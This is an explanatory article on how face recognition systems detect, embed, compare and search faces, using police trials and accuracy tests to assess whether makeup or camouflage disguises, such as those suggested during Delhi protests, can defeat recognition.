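# Face recognition systems and deliberate disguise: embeddings, gallery search, re-indexing, and whether makeup or camouflage works

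## How a face recogniser works and how its errors are counted

A face recognition system, or recogniser, is software that finds a face in an image, turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with those stored for known people. Engineers call the list an embedding and the stored collection a gallery. Phones use recognisers to unlock for their owners, passport offices use them to look for duplicate applications, and police forces use them to search crowds and recorded footage for people they want to find. Some people have tried to avoid recognition with paint, makeup, scarves and printed patterns. Researchers disagree about how well these methods work.

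On 11 October 2026, during protests in Delhi over alleged irregularities in a revision of the electoral rolls, the actor Richa Chadha posted a makeup tutorial on X and told protesters to "try using make-up to dodge surveillance/facial recognition cameras". She suggested painting on extra features, breaking up the skin with colour and concealing the eyebrows. The Free Press Journal, in *Richa Chadha Shares 'Make-Up Hack' To Dodge Facial Recognition During CJP Protests*, noted that this was her suggestion and not a verified technical fact. Outlook India and The Indian Express both looked into whether it would work. They traced the idea to CV Dazzle, a 2010 project of makeup and hairstyles by the American artist Adam Harvey, and cited a Ben-Gurion University experiment in which makeup hid volunteers from a recogniser. The Indian Express added that the Ben-Gurion team had used machine learning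 to design its makeup against specific models, and that the experiment did not show that unusual makeup in general would work. Outlook India wrote that newer networks make simple makeup tricks less reliable, but it cited no test. Days later McConvey (2026), in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*, reported that Delhi Police planned a network of facial recognition cameras.

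Whether such advice is any good depends on which part of the recogniser the paint affects.

### From image to embedding

Authors divide the pipeline into four to six stages, but the order is always detection, alignment, embedding, comparison and decision.

A face recogniser first runs a detector, which scans the image and returns a box around each face it finds. An older kind of detector, the Haar cascade, looks for simple arrangements of light and dark. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) notes that it remains popular, although neural networks such as MTCNN and RetinaFace now lead the field. Bold paint that breaks up those arrangements attacks the detector directly, and Harvey describes his CV Dazzle as a design that "evades detection". If the detector misses a face, none of the later stages run on it. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli,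 Dulake and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in lighting, partial obstruction and facial expression among the causes of missed faces. Detectors can also draw a box where there is no face.

The software then aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates, scales and crops the image so that they fall in standard positions. If it misplaces the landmarks, the crop comes out tilted or off-centre, and the next stage computes a worse embedding from it without flagging the fault. *CipherFace* (2025), a design for recognition on encrypted data, cites earlier research in which detection contributed up to 42% of overall performance and alignment another 6%. Those shares surely vary with the photographs, but they suggest that two recognisers with the same embedding model could respond quite differently to the same disguise.

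The embedding model, a trained neural network, then converts the crop into a list of numbers, which standards bodies call a template. The list usually has 512 numbers, though *CipherFace* lists one model that produces 128 and another that produces 4,096. The network is trained to produce lists that tend to be similar for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. This process discards much of the image. In an example from da Hora's *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), then to 512 numbers, and then to a single score. Da Hora objects to the reduction itself, regardless of its accuracy.

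An operator watching the screen would not notice a failure at the embedding stage, because the box is still on the face even though the numbers computed from it no longer closely match those on file. Some evasion tools, such as *AuraMask* (2026), a system for making photo filters that interfere with recognition, target only the embedding stage and leave detection and alignment alone.

### Comparison and decision

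To compare two embeddings, most current systems treat each as an arrow in space and measure the angle between them. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, which is the product of the two arrows' lengths, means that only direction affects the result. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

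In a simplified example with two numbers per face, the embeddings could be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If the second embedding were (−0.8, 0.6), the score would be −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Some systems store straight-line distances instead. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank the candidates in the same order.

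The recogniser reports a match if the similarity score reaches a chosen threshold. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for monitoring crowds and finding missing people, sets its threshold at 0.72. In a test on 200 pairs of faces, some of the same person and some of different people, 93% of the matches it reported were correct, and it matched 81% of the same-person pairs. The test covered crowd lighting and partly hidden faces but not deliberate disguise, and 200 pairs is a small sample. Because the system missed about one in five same-person pairs even without deliberate disguise, its failure to match someone wearing face paint doesn't show that the paint worked.

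A threshold is meaningful only for the model it was set for. A score of 0.72 from one network does not mean the same as 0.72 from another, and commercial products often use their own scales, on which 4.0 may be a sensible threshold.

### An undetected face and an unrecognised one

Petrelli and colleagues separate detection failure, in which the software finds no face, from recognition failure, in which it finds a known face but gives no name or the wrong one. Press coverage of disguises often confuses the two. If a phone camera draws no box around a painted face, the paint has prevented that phone's detector from finding the face. This isn't evidence of what a police embedding model would compute if another detector found it. Makeup can also leave a face detectable but shift its embedding enough to prevent a match, as The Indian Express explained.

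Missed detections matter less in video because the camera gets many chances to capture a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these products, takes this into account in its scoring. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives the example of a woman, Marcia, who walks through a clip while the software loses her and finds her again, so that it searches the gallery three times. Her scores are 1.626, 2.798 and 4.498, and the threshold is 4.0. In the two searches where Marcia scores below the threshold, another woman, Mary, scores highest, but she is also below it. NIST counts the clip as a success because one search returned Marcia above the threshold, so a disguise that worked only in the other two searches would have failed. NIST does not report missed detections, again because one successful search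 is enough.

The same evaluation shows that recognition of moving people has improved greatly. In a sports arena, the best system missed 24% of the people it should have found in 2015 and 3% in 2024. The miss rate fell from 35% to 5% on a concourse, and from 62% to 20% in news footage of celebrities, who were often filmed from the side. None of these people were hiding, and NIST put evasion outside the scope of the evaluation, so the figures are only a baseline and don't measure resistance to disguise.

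### Counting errors

Recognisers do two jobs. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. Identification searches a gallery to find out whose face it is, and this is the job that matters at a protest. A watchlist is a small gallery of people the police are looking for. The probe is the new image that the system searches with.

An identification system can go wrong in two ways, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, define a rate for each:

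- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person at or above the threshold. These are misses.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person who is not enrolled that nonetheless return somebody at or above the threshold. These are false alarms.

NIST also counts it as an error when the software produces no template from an image, so a miss rate alone does not show whether a disguise defeated the detector or the embedding model.

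Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an operator runs 100 searches for people in the gallery and 100 for people not in it, then sorts the scores into bands.

| Similarity score | Enrolled people: score of the right person | People not enrolled: highest score of anyone |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 | 25 |
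| 0.4 to 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | 60 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system misses 10 of the 100 enrolled people and raises 5 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the false alarms to 1 but increases the misses to 20. At 0.4, there are 5 misses and 15 false alarms. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the scores in the columns overlap.

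If every enrolled person wears a disguise that lowers their score by 0.1, misses at the 0.5 threshold double from 10 to 20, because everyone who used to score between 0.5 and 0.6 now falls below it. An operator who notices can lower the threshold to 0.4, which brings misses back to 10 but raises false alarms from 5 to 15. Most enrolled people are still recognised at either threshold. The effect of a disguise therefore depends on how far it lowers the score, how close the wearer's score already was to the threshold, and how many false alarms the operator will accept.

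Operators of live watchlists tolerate very few false alerts. If 10,000 people who are on no list walk past a camera and the false positive identification rate is 1%, officers receive 100 false alerts. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police study in London that estimated a rate of 0.017% with a watchlist of 10,000, which would mean about two false alerts in the same crowd. That system correctly identified 89% of the test subjects. Hom and colleagues cite the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the Federal Trade Commission barred from using facial recognition in 2023 after its system had produced thousands of false matches. A high match threshold reduces false alerts, but it also makes it easier for a disguised person to avoid a match. Indian law has no dedicated rules on the thresholds police may use, according to The Indian Express.

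Grother and colleagues say that searches of recorded footage after an event effectively have a threshold of zero. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, and a human examiner always reviews them. In their 2021 tests on 12 million mugshots, the best systems missed close to 0.1% of enrolled people when the right face only had to rank first. When the testers allowed only one false alarm per thousand searches, the two best systems missed between 3% and 5%, and nearly all the others missed more than 8%. These figures are out of date, but the gap between the two settings matters for disguise. Makeup that keeps a protester's score below the threshold for a live alert may still leave that protester near the top of the candidate list in a search of the footage a week later.

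The gap also complicates comparisons between experiments. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), like many academic papers, reports rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person heads the list. Grother and colleagues object that this measure ignores the score, so a weak hit counts as much as a strong one. A disguise that lowers the right person's score below the threshold can therefore seem useless by rank-1 accuracy if that person still heads the list. A low score does not prove that two photographs show different people, since a poor photograph of the right person can also produce one.

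### The vocabulary of disguise

Dodging is altering one's appearance to avoid being recognised. Impersonation is altering it to be recognised as a particular other person, which is much harder because the embedding has to land near that person's, not just away from the wearer's usual one. Petrelli and colleagues use "dodging" more narrowly, to mean being mistaken for any other person, and use "evasion" when the system matches the wearer to nobody. The broader definition above covers both, since in either case the recogniser fails to name the right person.

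Researchers also distinguish physical attacks, which change the face before the camera captures it, from digital attacks, which change the image file afterwards. Results for altered files may not hold for painted skin, because light, angle and movement change how the paint appears to the camera.

The disguiser's knowledge of the system matters as much as the medium. A disguiser with white-box knowledge has the embedding model itself and can calculate how each small change to the image would move the embedding. A disguiser with black-box knowledge can at most submit images and observe the scores or decisions that come back. Disguisers who lack access to the target model commonly use a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and hope that whatever fools it will also fool the target.

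Chadha's tutorial proposes physical dodging with black-box knowledge and no surrogate. A protester who follows it does not know which detector or embedding model the police run, what threshold they use, or which photograph of the protester, if any, is in the gallery. The protester also receives no score showing whether the makeup made a difference.

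## How a network learns to turn a face into an embedding

Police can add a protester to a gallery with a single photograph, and the embedding model was probably not trained on that person's face. The model must still place the photograph close to any later one of the same person. How it learns to do this for people outside its training data also determines which changes in appearance it can handle.

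### Why an ordinary classifier is not enough

The obvious way to teach a network about faces is to train it as a classifier, but a classifier can only identify people in its training set. Its last layer holds one list of weights for each of those people and produces one score per person. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and training adjusts the network until the right person gets most of the probability. If a classifier trained on 10,000 people receives a photograph of somebody else, it still divides the whole probability among those 10,000. To add a new person, an engineer would have to add another list of weights and train the network again.

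Early deep-learning systems worked around this by training a classifier, removing its last layer and using the numbers from an earlier layer as the embedding. In *FaceNet*, which describes a recogniser built at Google, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) objected that this method was indirect, since engineers could only hope that those numbers would suit new faces. These embeddings were also long, often with thousands of numbers. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) argued in *ArcFace* that a classifier's embeddings separate the people it was trained on but are not distinctive enough for people outside the training set.

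A classifier only has to put each face on the right side of the boundaries between known people, so it can place two photographs of one person far apart and still classify both correctly. It has no boundaries for someone who wasn't in the training data, so the system can rely only on the distance between two photographs. Both papers therefore trained the network to make that distance indicate whether the photographs show the same person. If the network learns to place photographs of the same person close together for many people in training, it should do the same for people it hasn't seen.

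A network isn't guaranteed to work on new people, so researchers test it on people whose photos weren't used in training. Schroff and colleagues set aside about a million images of such people for testing. Their best network matched 89.4% of the same-person pairs while wrongly matching about one in a thousand pairs of different people.

### Learning from triplets

FaceNet learned from three photographs at a time: an anchor, a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of someone else). For each triplet, the network tries to reduce this quantity, the triplet loss:

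loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + α)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, each scaled to length 1. The squared distance to the stranger must exceed the squared distance to the matching photograph by at least the margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. The total loss is the sum over all triplets.

Suppose the anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the positive and 0.75 with the negative. The squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, which gives 0.40 and 0.50. The positive is already closer, but only by 0.10, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.10. Training changes the network's weights slightly to reduce it. If the similarities later reach 0.85 and 0.70, the squared distances are 0.30 and 0.60. The sum is then 0.30 − 0.60 + 0.20 = −0.10, which counts as a loss of zero, so this triplet no longer changes the weights.

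Most triplets picked at random are in that position from early on, so the choice of triplets matters. If training always used the hardest ones, mislabelled and badly taken photographs would dominate. Very hard negatives early in training can also make the network collapse, giving every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues mostly chose negatives that were further away than the positive but still within the margin, as in the example. They trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people. The network correctly classified 99.63% of pairs on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard academic test of the time.

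### Adding a margin to the angle

The number of possible triplets explodes as the dataset grows, and finding useful ones is difficult. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by going back to the classifier and making its task harder. They treated each person's list of weights in the last layer as a centre, an arrow in the same 512-number space as the embeddings. They gave all the centres and embeddings fixed lengths, so that only the angles between them counted. Then they added a penalty to the angle between each face and its own centre:

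loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

θ_y is the angle between the face and the centre of the right person, and the sum runs over the angles θ_j to everyone else's centre. The scale s, set at 64, stretches the cosines so that the probabilities can come close to 0 or 1. The margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees.

Suppose a face is 60 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the only rival centre. Without the margin, the two cosines are 0.50 and 0.34. Multiplied by 64, they become 32 and 21.9, which gives the right person a probability above 99.99%, so the network learns almost nothing more from this face. The margin raises the angle used in the formula from 60 to 88.6 degrees. The target cosine drops to about 0.02 and the scaled score to 1.5, far below the rival's 21.9, and the loss rises from nearly zero to about 20. If the rival stays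 where it is, training has to bring the face within about 41 degrees of its centre before the right person has the higher score again.

The margin is used only during training. Engineers then discard the centres and keep the network that computes the embeddings. Both methods control only the angles or distances between embeddings and leave the orientation of the whole space arbitrary, so two separately trained networks produce unrelated lists of numbers for the same face.

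Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect on photographs of people outside the training set. Photographs in LFW lay on average 28 degrees from the middle of their person's cluster, compared with 34 degrees for a classifier that used angles but no margin. The average angle from each person to the nearest other person rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees, so the margin mainly tightened each person's cluster. Triplet loss produced clusters about as tight as ArcFace's, but the average angle to the nearest other person was only 56 degrees.

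The difference in accuracy was small on ordinary photographs and larger on difficult ones. These figures are the percentages of pairs that the same network design judged correctly after training on the same half a million images:

| Training objective | LFW: ordinary photographs | CFP-FP: front view against profile | AgeDB-30: large age gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 99.08 | 94.39 | 92.33 |
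| Triplet loss | 98.98 | 91.90 | 89.98 |
| ArcFace | 99.53 | 95.56 | 95.15 |

Deng and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. The training set was far smaller than FaceNet's, so triplet loss may have performed worse for lack of data.

### What the network learns to ignore

Both objectives push the embeddings of photographs of the same person together, whatever made the photographs differ. If one training photograph shows a woman in daylight and another shows her under a lamp, the network can lower its loss by giving less weight to lighting, without an engineer writing a rule for it. Tolerance of head angle, expression, ageing and everyday makeup develops in the same way, if the training set shows the same people with and without each change. Engineers can sometimes supply variation that the training set lacks. Kilany and Mahfouz, in their survey of face verification, describe methods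 that generate extra views of a face from one photograph so that the network can learn to discount pose.

The tolerance is only partial. Deng and colleagues' strongest network was 99.82% accurate on LFW, but 92.08% on a variant with larger differences in pose and 95.45% on one with larger differences in age. Individual human judges were less accurate on all three, at 97.27%, 81.21% and 82.32%. Makeup also reduced recognition in the Ben-Gurion experiment described in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021). An ArcFace network identified the volunteers in 47.57% of frames without makeup and 33.73% with randomly chosen, natural-looking makeup.

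Training does not penalize the network for moving an embedding in response to changes that are absent from the training photographs. The loss is a sum over those photographs, so if nobody in them has blue wedges painted across the cheeks, no term grows when the paint moves an embedding. The network's response to such paint is a by-product of the rest of its training.

Training may still make a network tolerant of face paint as a by-product, since a network that can use the shape of a nose under many kinds of light may also be able to use it under paint. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested random stripes and chevrons laid over photographs and found that several networks lost almost no accuracy. Nobody can tell from the training objective alone whether a particular network will cope with a particular pattern.

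### Larger datasets, poor images and newer designs

Because so much depends on what the training photographs contain, developers have collected far more of them. Deng and colleagues trained the same 100-layer network with the same loss on two datasets, then searched a gallery of 1.58 million images at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The network identified 26.6% of the probes after training on half a million images of 10,000 people, and 81.0% after training on 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Adding images of Asian celebrities to the larger dataset raised this to 84.8%.

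Adding more images helps less and less, however. In an experiment with a smaller FaceNet model, increasing the training set from 2.6 million images to 26 million raised the share of same-person pairs it matched from 76.3% to 85.1%, but a further tenfold increase added only about one percentage point. Clean labels also matter. Deng and colleagues' refined set of 85,000 people slightly outperformed one with about twice as many people.

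Some surveillance images are too degraded to show who the person is. In *AdaFace*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) point out that a network can lower its training loss on such images by using clothing colour or image resolution, which won't help it recognise the person elsewhere. They argue that the way training treats a difficult image should depend on the image's quality. A sharp photograph that the network gets wrong probably contains identity information it has not yet learned to use, whereas a very blurred one may contain none.

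ArcFace makes no such distinction. Kim and colleagues derived how its margin scales the training signal from each image, by the factor

cos m + sin m × (cos θ / sin θ)

With m at 0.5, the factor is 1.71 for a face 30 degrees from its centre, 1.15 at 60 degrees and 0.88 at 90 degrees. Faces already close to their centre produce little training signal anyway, but among those that do need correcting, the factor gives the least weight to the hardest, whether they are sharp or blurred.

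AdaFace instead varies the margin with image quality, which it estimates from the length of the embedding before it is scaled to 1. In a sample of 1,534 training images, this length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard image-quality score, so it is a rough guide at best, but it requires no extra network. The loss emphasises hard examples when the length suggests a good image and easy examples when it suggests a poor one. Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, most of them with many low-quality images. If the training set contained a sharp photograph of someone in heavy makeup, the loss would, by the same logic, emphasise it as a hard example.

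The network's internal design has changed too. FaceNet and ArcFace used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and combine local patterns into larger ones layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much information each patch should take from the others. This lets it relate distant parts of a face in fewer steps, though some versions first compare only neighbouring patches.

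Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested three transformers, which scored between 99.5% and 99.8% on LFW, and three convolutional networks from the IResNet family, which scored 98.8% or 98.9%. One of the transformers had trained on the same dataset as the convolutional networks. However, Deng and colleagues had reported 99.83% for a convolutional network years earlier. Differences in how the two teams prepared and scored the images could explain why their convolutional networks scored differently. Results this close to 100% are a poor basis for choosing between designs, although the transformers also tended to withstand face paint better.

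Some developers now train on artificial faces, partly because researchers have withdrawn several datasets of real people over concerns about consent. In the same tests, two convolutional networks trained on synthetic faces scored 97.2% and 98.5% on LFW, against 98.8% for a network of the same size trained on real ones. The two synthetic sets came from different generators, which may explain some of the spread. A synthetic dataset can teach a network to tolerate only the changes its generator produces, so unseen disguises remain a problem unless someone generates them.

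### Where in the face the evidence lies

If a network relied on one small region of the face, a person in disguise would only need to cover that region. Researchers have tried to find which regions a network relies on by covering parts of the face and measuring how the score changes, or by tracing the score back through the network.

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) took the first approach in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*. They altered one photograph of a pair with 500 random masks, recorded the similarity score each time and calculated which pixels tended to raise it. These pixels were generally around the eyes, nose and mouth, but for one pair the network relied more on a cheek and for another on an open mouth. When a face mask or another object hid part of the face, the network could still match the person from the visible parts, though with a slightly lower score.

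Lu and colleagues also blanked out pixels in order of importance, from the first few to the entire image, and measured accuracy on matching pairs as they went. Accuracy averaged only 23% over the whole range, so recognition failed well before the face was completely blanked out. *Adversarial Camouflage* cites this work as evidence that recognisers are highly robust to losing their most important pixels, but that seems too strong.

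Studies disagree about which single facial feature matters most. In *VOIDFace* (2025), a privacy-preserving design with separate networks for separate patches of the face, the nose patch gave the highest accuracy. Removing it significantly lowered accuracy, while removing either eye usually had no effect. *NullFace* (2025), a method for anonymising photographs, also found the nose important. In a test on 1,000 people from each of two datasets, leaving the nose visible revealed more about identity than leaving both the eyes and mouth visible. But *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks the eyes first, the nose second and the mouth a distant third.

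The rankings may disagree partly because each team drew its regions differently. *VOIDFace* removed one eye at a time, and the remaining eye presumably supplied much of the same information. The inpainting researchers used rectangular masks, padded around the eyes but not around the nose or mouth, so their eye masks probably also hid some of the surrounding face. All three rankings are averages, so they may not hold for a particular person's face.

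Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, traced similarity scores from nine convolutional networks back to the pixels in photographs of 1,000 individual celebrities. Of the most influential 1% of pixels, 18.9% to 29.7% were on the nose, depending on the network, and about half were on facial skin outside the named features. Nearly all the rest of the face also contributed. In one example, thousands of other pixels each had about a tenth of the influence of the strongest.

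The location of the most influential pixels varied between people and between photographs of the same person. In photographs of one celebrity, the nose contained from 4% to 44% of them. Lighting, expression, camera angle and makeup could all have contributed to the variation, so a map made from one portrait may be a poor guide to which parts of the face matter in a street camera's image.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues then covered that top 1%, about 125 pixels in a 112-by-112 crop. Cosine similarity fell by 0.115 on average, about four times the 0.029 drop from covering the same number of random pixels, and the effect carried over to other networks. Even so, a fall of 0.115 would stop a match only for someone whose score was already close to the threshold.

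## How one face is searched against millions

The gap between a person's score and the threshold depends partly on how many other people are in the gallery. Each extra face is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person on camera, so the operator of a large gallery has to set a stricter threshold or accept more false alarms. Galleries now in use range from about a thousand images to tens of billions.

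### Galleries of thousands, millions and billions

Watchlists for live cameras are the smallest galleries. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported that South Wales Police typically loaded about 1,000 images for a deployment and London's Metropolitan Police close to 10,000. He wrote the study for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which tested a newer system in 2026 and estimated results for lists of 18,000 and 1,800. Those sizes may reflect growth in police lists, or the laboratory may have chosen them because they are a tenth and a hundredth of its own test list.

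Mugshot files and passport and visa databases can hold photos of millions of people. NIST's largest test gallery, which stands in for a national mugshot file, has 12 million. The Home Office says trained operators in every UK police force use facial recognition software to search the Police National Database.

The American company Clearview AI has built a far larger gallery by collecting photographs from the public web, and sells searches to police forces and government agencies. *Clearview AI*, a profile in the trade publication Biometric Update, puts the collection at more than 70 billion images. *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, from the same publication, reports that the company's chief executive gave a figure of 50 billion in mid-2024, up from 40 billion the previous November. These are the company's own figures, and they are counts of images,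 not people. Seventy billion images would average more than eight for every person alive, though some people will have hundreds of photographs online and others none.

A search has more chances to find a person when the gallery holds several photographs of them. Mansfield mentions guidance that police should, for this reason, consider putting more than one image of a person on a watchlist. Extra photographs could also help against disguise, because makeup that moves an embedding away from a plain custody photograph might move it towards a party photograph in which the person wore similar makeup.

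### Searching without comparing every face

The simplest method is exhaustive search, in which the software computes the probe's similarity to every stored embedding and sorts the results. With 512 numbers per embedding, searching a watchlist of 10,000 takes about 5 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few thousandths of a second. A gallery of 12 million takes about 6 billion multiplications, and at four bytes per number the embeddings fill roughly 25 gigabytes of memory. A well-equipped server can search it in about a second. For 70 billion images, each search would need 36 trillion multiplications over 143 terabytes of data.

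Engineers therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour indexes for very large galleries. These data structures let the software skip most comparisons, at the risk of missing the correct match. There are three common designs, and engineers often combine them.

- Clustering sorts the gallery into groups of similar embeddings, each with a centre. Suppose 12 million embeddings form 4,000 clusters of about 3,000. The software compares the probe with the 4,000 centres, opens the 40 nearest clusters and searches only those, which comes to about 124,000 comparisons instead of 12 million. If the right person's embedding is in the 41st cluster, the search misses it.
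- Compression replaces each embedding with a short code. The software might cut the 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and record, for each group, which of 256 standard patterns is closest. Each pattern number takes one byte, so the embedding shrinks from 2,048 bytes to 64, and 70 billion of them shrink from 143 terabytes to about 4.5. The scores become approximate, and two faces with similar scores can swap places. A common remedy is to use the codes to draw up a shortlist and then rescore the shortlist with the full embeddings.
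- A neighbour graph links each embedding to a few dozen others close to it. The search starts somewhere in the graph and keeps moving to whichever linked embedding is most similar to the probe. It may need only a few thousand comparisons, but it can stop at an embedding that is better than all its neighbours and still not the best in the gallery. The links also take up memory.

Engineers measure the loss by recall, the share of the true nearest embeddings that the index finds. They can raise recall by searching more clusters or following more links, but this slows the search. The index is built from one model's embeddings, so engineers must also rebuild it when they change the model.

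An average recall figure may overstate how well the index works when the person being sought is in disguise. A clean photograph usually produces an embedding well inside the right cluster, so a search of a few clusters will find its match. Paint or a bad camera angle can push the embedding towards the edge of that cluster or into another one. The software may then never compare the probe with the right person, even though an exhaustive search would have put that person near the top. A live watchlist of a few thousand faces avoids this problem because it is small enough to search exhaustively. Processing the video is harder. Mansfield notes that when many people are in view, the software may have to limit how many faces it processes per frame, or how many frames it processes.

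### Why a larger gallery needs a stricter threshold

Suppose that any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance per comparison. With 10,000 people on a watchlist, this comes to about 1%. With 12 million people in the gallery, the average search for someone who isn't enrolled produces 12 false matches, and it is almost certain to produce at least one. To bring the chance back down to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until p is about 8 in 10 billion. With 70 billion images, p would have to be about 1.4 in 10 trillion.

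A stricter threshold also rejects some genuine matches. Suppose that strangers' cosine scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Suppose also that a woman's photographs normally score 0.50 against her stored image, and a disguise lowers this to 0.40. Bad lighting could lower it as much.

| Gallery | Threshold for a 1% chance of a false match | Typical best score among strangers | Without disguise: 0.50 | With disguise: 0.40 |
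|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.26 | Match | Match |
| 12 million | 0.42 | 0.37 | Match | No match, but probably top of a ranked list |
| 70 billion | 0.51 | 0.47 | No match, but probably top of a ranked list | No match, and about 400th on a ranked list |

The disguise fails against the watchlist but prevents a match in the gallery of 12 million. With 70 billion images, the threshold is so strict that the woman isn't matched even without the disguise, and wearing it only moves her down the ranked list. Her face and the embedding model are the same in each row, so a claim that some makeup "beats facial recognition" means little without the size of the gallery.

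Comparisons are not independent, because some people resemble many others and relatives resemble one another. The average of 12 false matches still holds, but the matches cluster, so some searches return many and others none. In Mansfield's tests, photographs of one volunteer scored above the usual threshold against five strangers, and Mansfield found no specific reason. The bell curve also understates the risk of false matches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that strangers' scores tend to rise with gallery size, because a larger gallery contains more people who look like any given person. If very high scores between strangers are more common than a bell curve predicts, the threshold has to rise further than it does in the table.

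### What happened on British streets

Mansfield's trial shows how these quantities behave with real cameras, and it is the source of the 89% hit rate and 0.017% false alert rate that Petrelli and colleagues cite. The laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, most through agencies that supply extras and some from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the recruits walked repeatedly past police cameras on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in the centre of Cardiff, among crowds the researchers estimated at about 132,000 people over five days.

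The volunteers were not on the police watchlists that day, because an alert would have interrupted the operation. Mansfield's team saved the video and later ran it through the same software, NEC's NeoFace, against a list of the volunteers plus about 178,000 custody photographs. To measure false alerts, they ran it again without the volunteers' photographs. The list was about 20 times larger than any that police had used. A list of ordinary size would have produced too few false alerts to study.

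At the strictest threshold the team tried, 0.64, the software found the volunteers on 79% of about 4,000 walks and raised no false alerts for them. At 0.56 it found them on 94%, with false alerts on 1.15% of walks. At the default of 0.60 it found them on 85%. The team raised this to 89% by relaxing the face detector's settings, which recovered about a quarter of the misses without changing the embedding or the threshold.

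For smaller watchlists, Mansfield scaled the false alert rate in proportion to the number of images, which is a good approximation while the rate is low. He measured a rate of 0.30% with 178,000 images at the default threshold, which scales to 0.017% with 10,000 images, or one false alert for every 6,000 people who pass. Both rates correspond to about one false match per 59 million comparisons. If the proportion held for a gallery of 12 million, each person walking past would set off an average of 0.2 false matches, and a crowd of 30,000 would set off about 6,000.

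In March 2026 the laboratory published a test of a newer product on the same video. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives these results, with scores on Corsight's own scale:

| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts, list of 180,000 | Estimated false alerts, list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
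| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

The table shows that a larger gallery lowers the hit rate when the false alert rate stays the same. An operator with 18,000 images who accepts one false alert in about 2,000 can use a threshold of 50 and find 91.7% of the people on the list. With 180,000 images, the same false alert rate requires a threshold of 60, and the hit rate drops to 86.7%.

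The table also gives a rough idea of what a disguise would do. If everyone on the list wore a disguise that took 8 points off their score, the hit rate at a threshold of 55 would fall from 89.3% to 83.1%, which is the current rate at a threshold of 63. The disguise would help about one wearer in sixteen. The rest would be recognised anyway or would have been missed without it. Only tests on painted faces can show how many points real makeup removes.

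Even at a lenient threshold of 40, the Corsight software missed the volunteers on 4.6% of walks. Many of these misses probably had little to do with the embedding. In the earlier trial, hit rates fell when the street was crowded, and on the busiest day the software found 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm, compared with 91% of taller ones. Mansfield suspects that other people blocked the camera's view.

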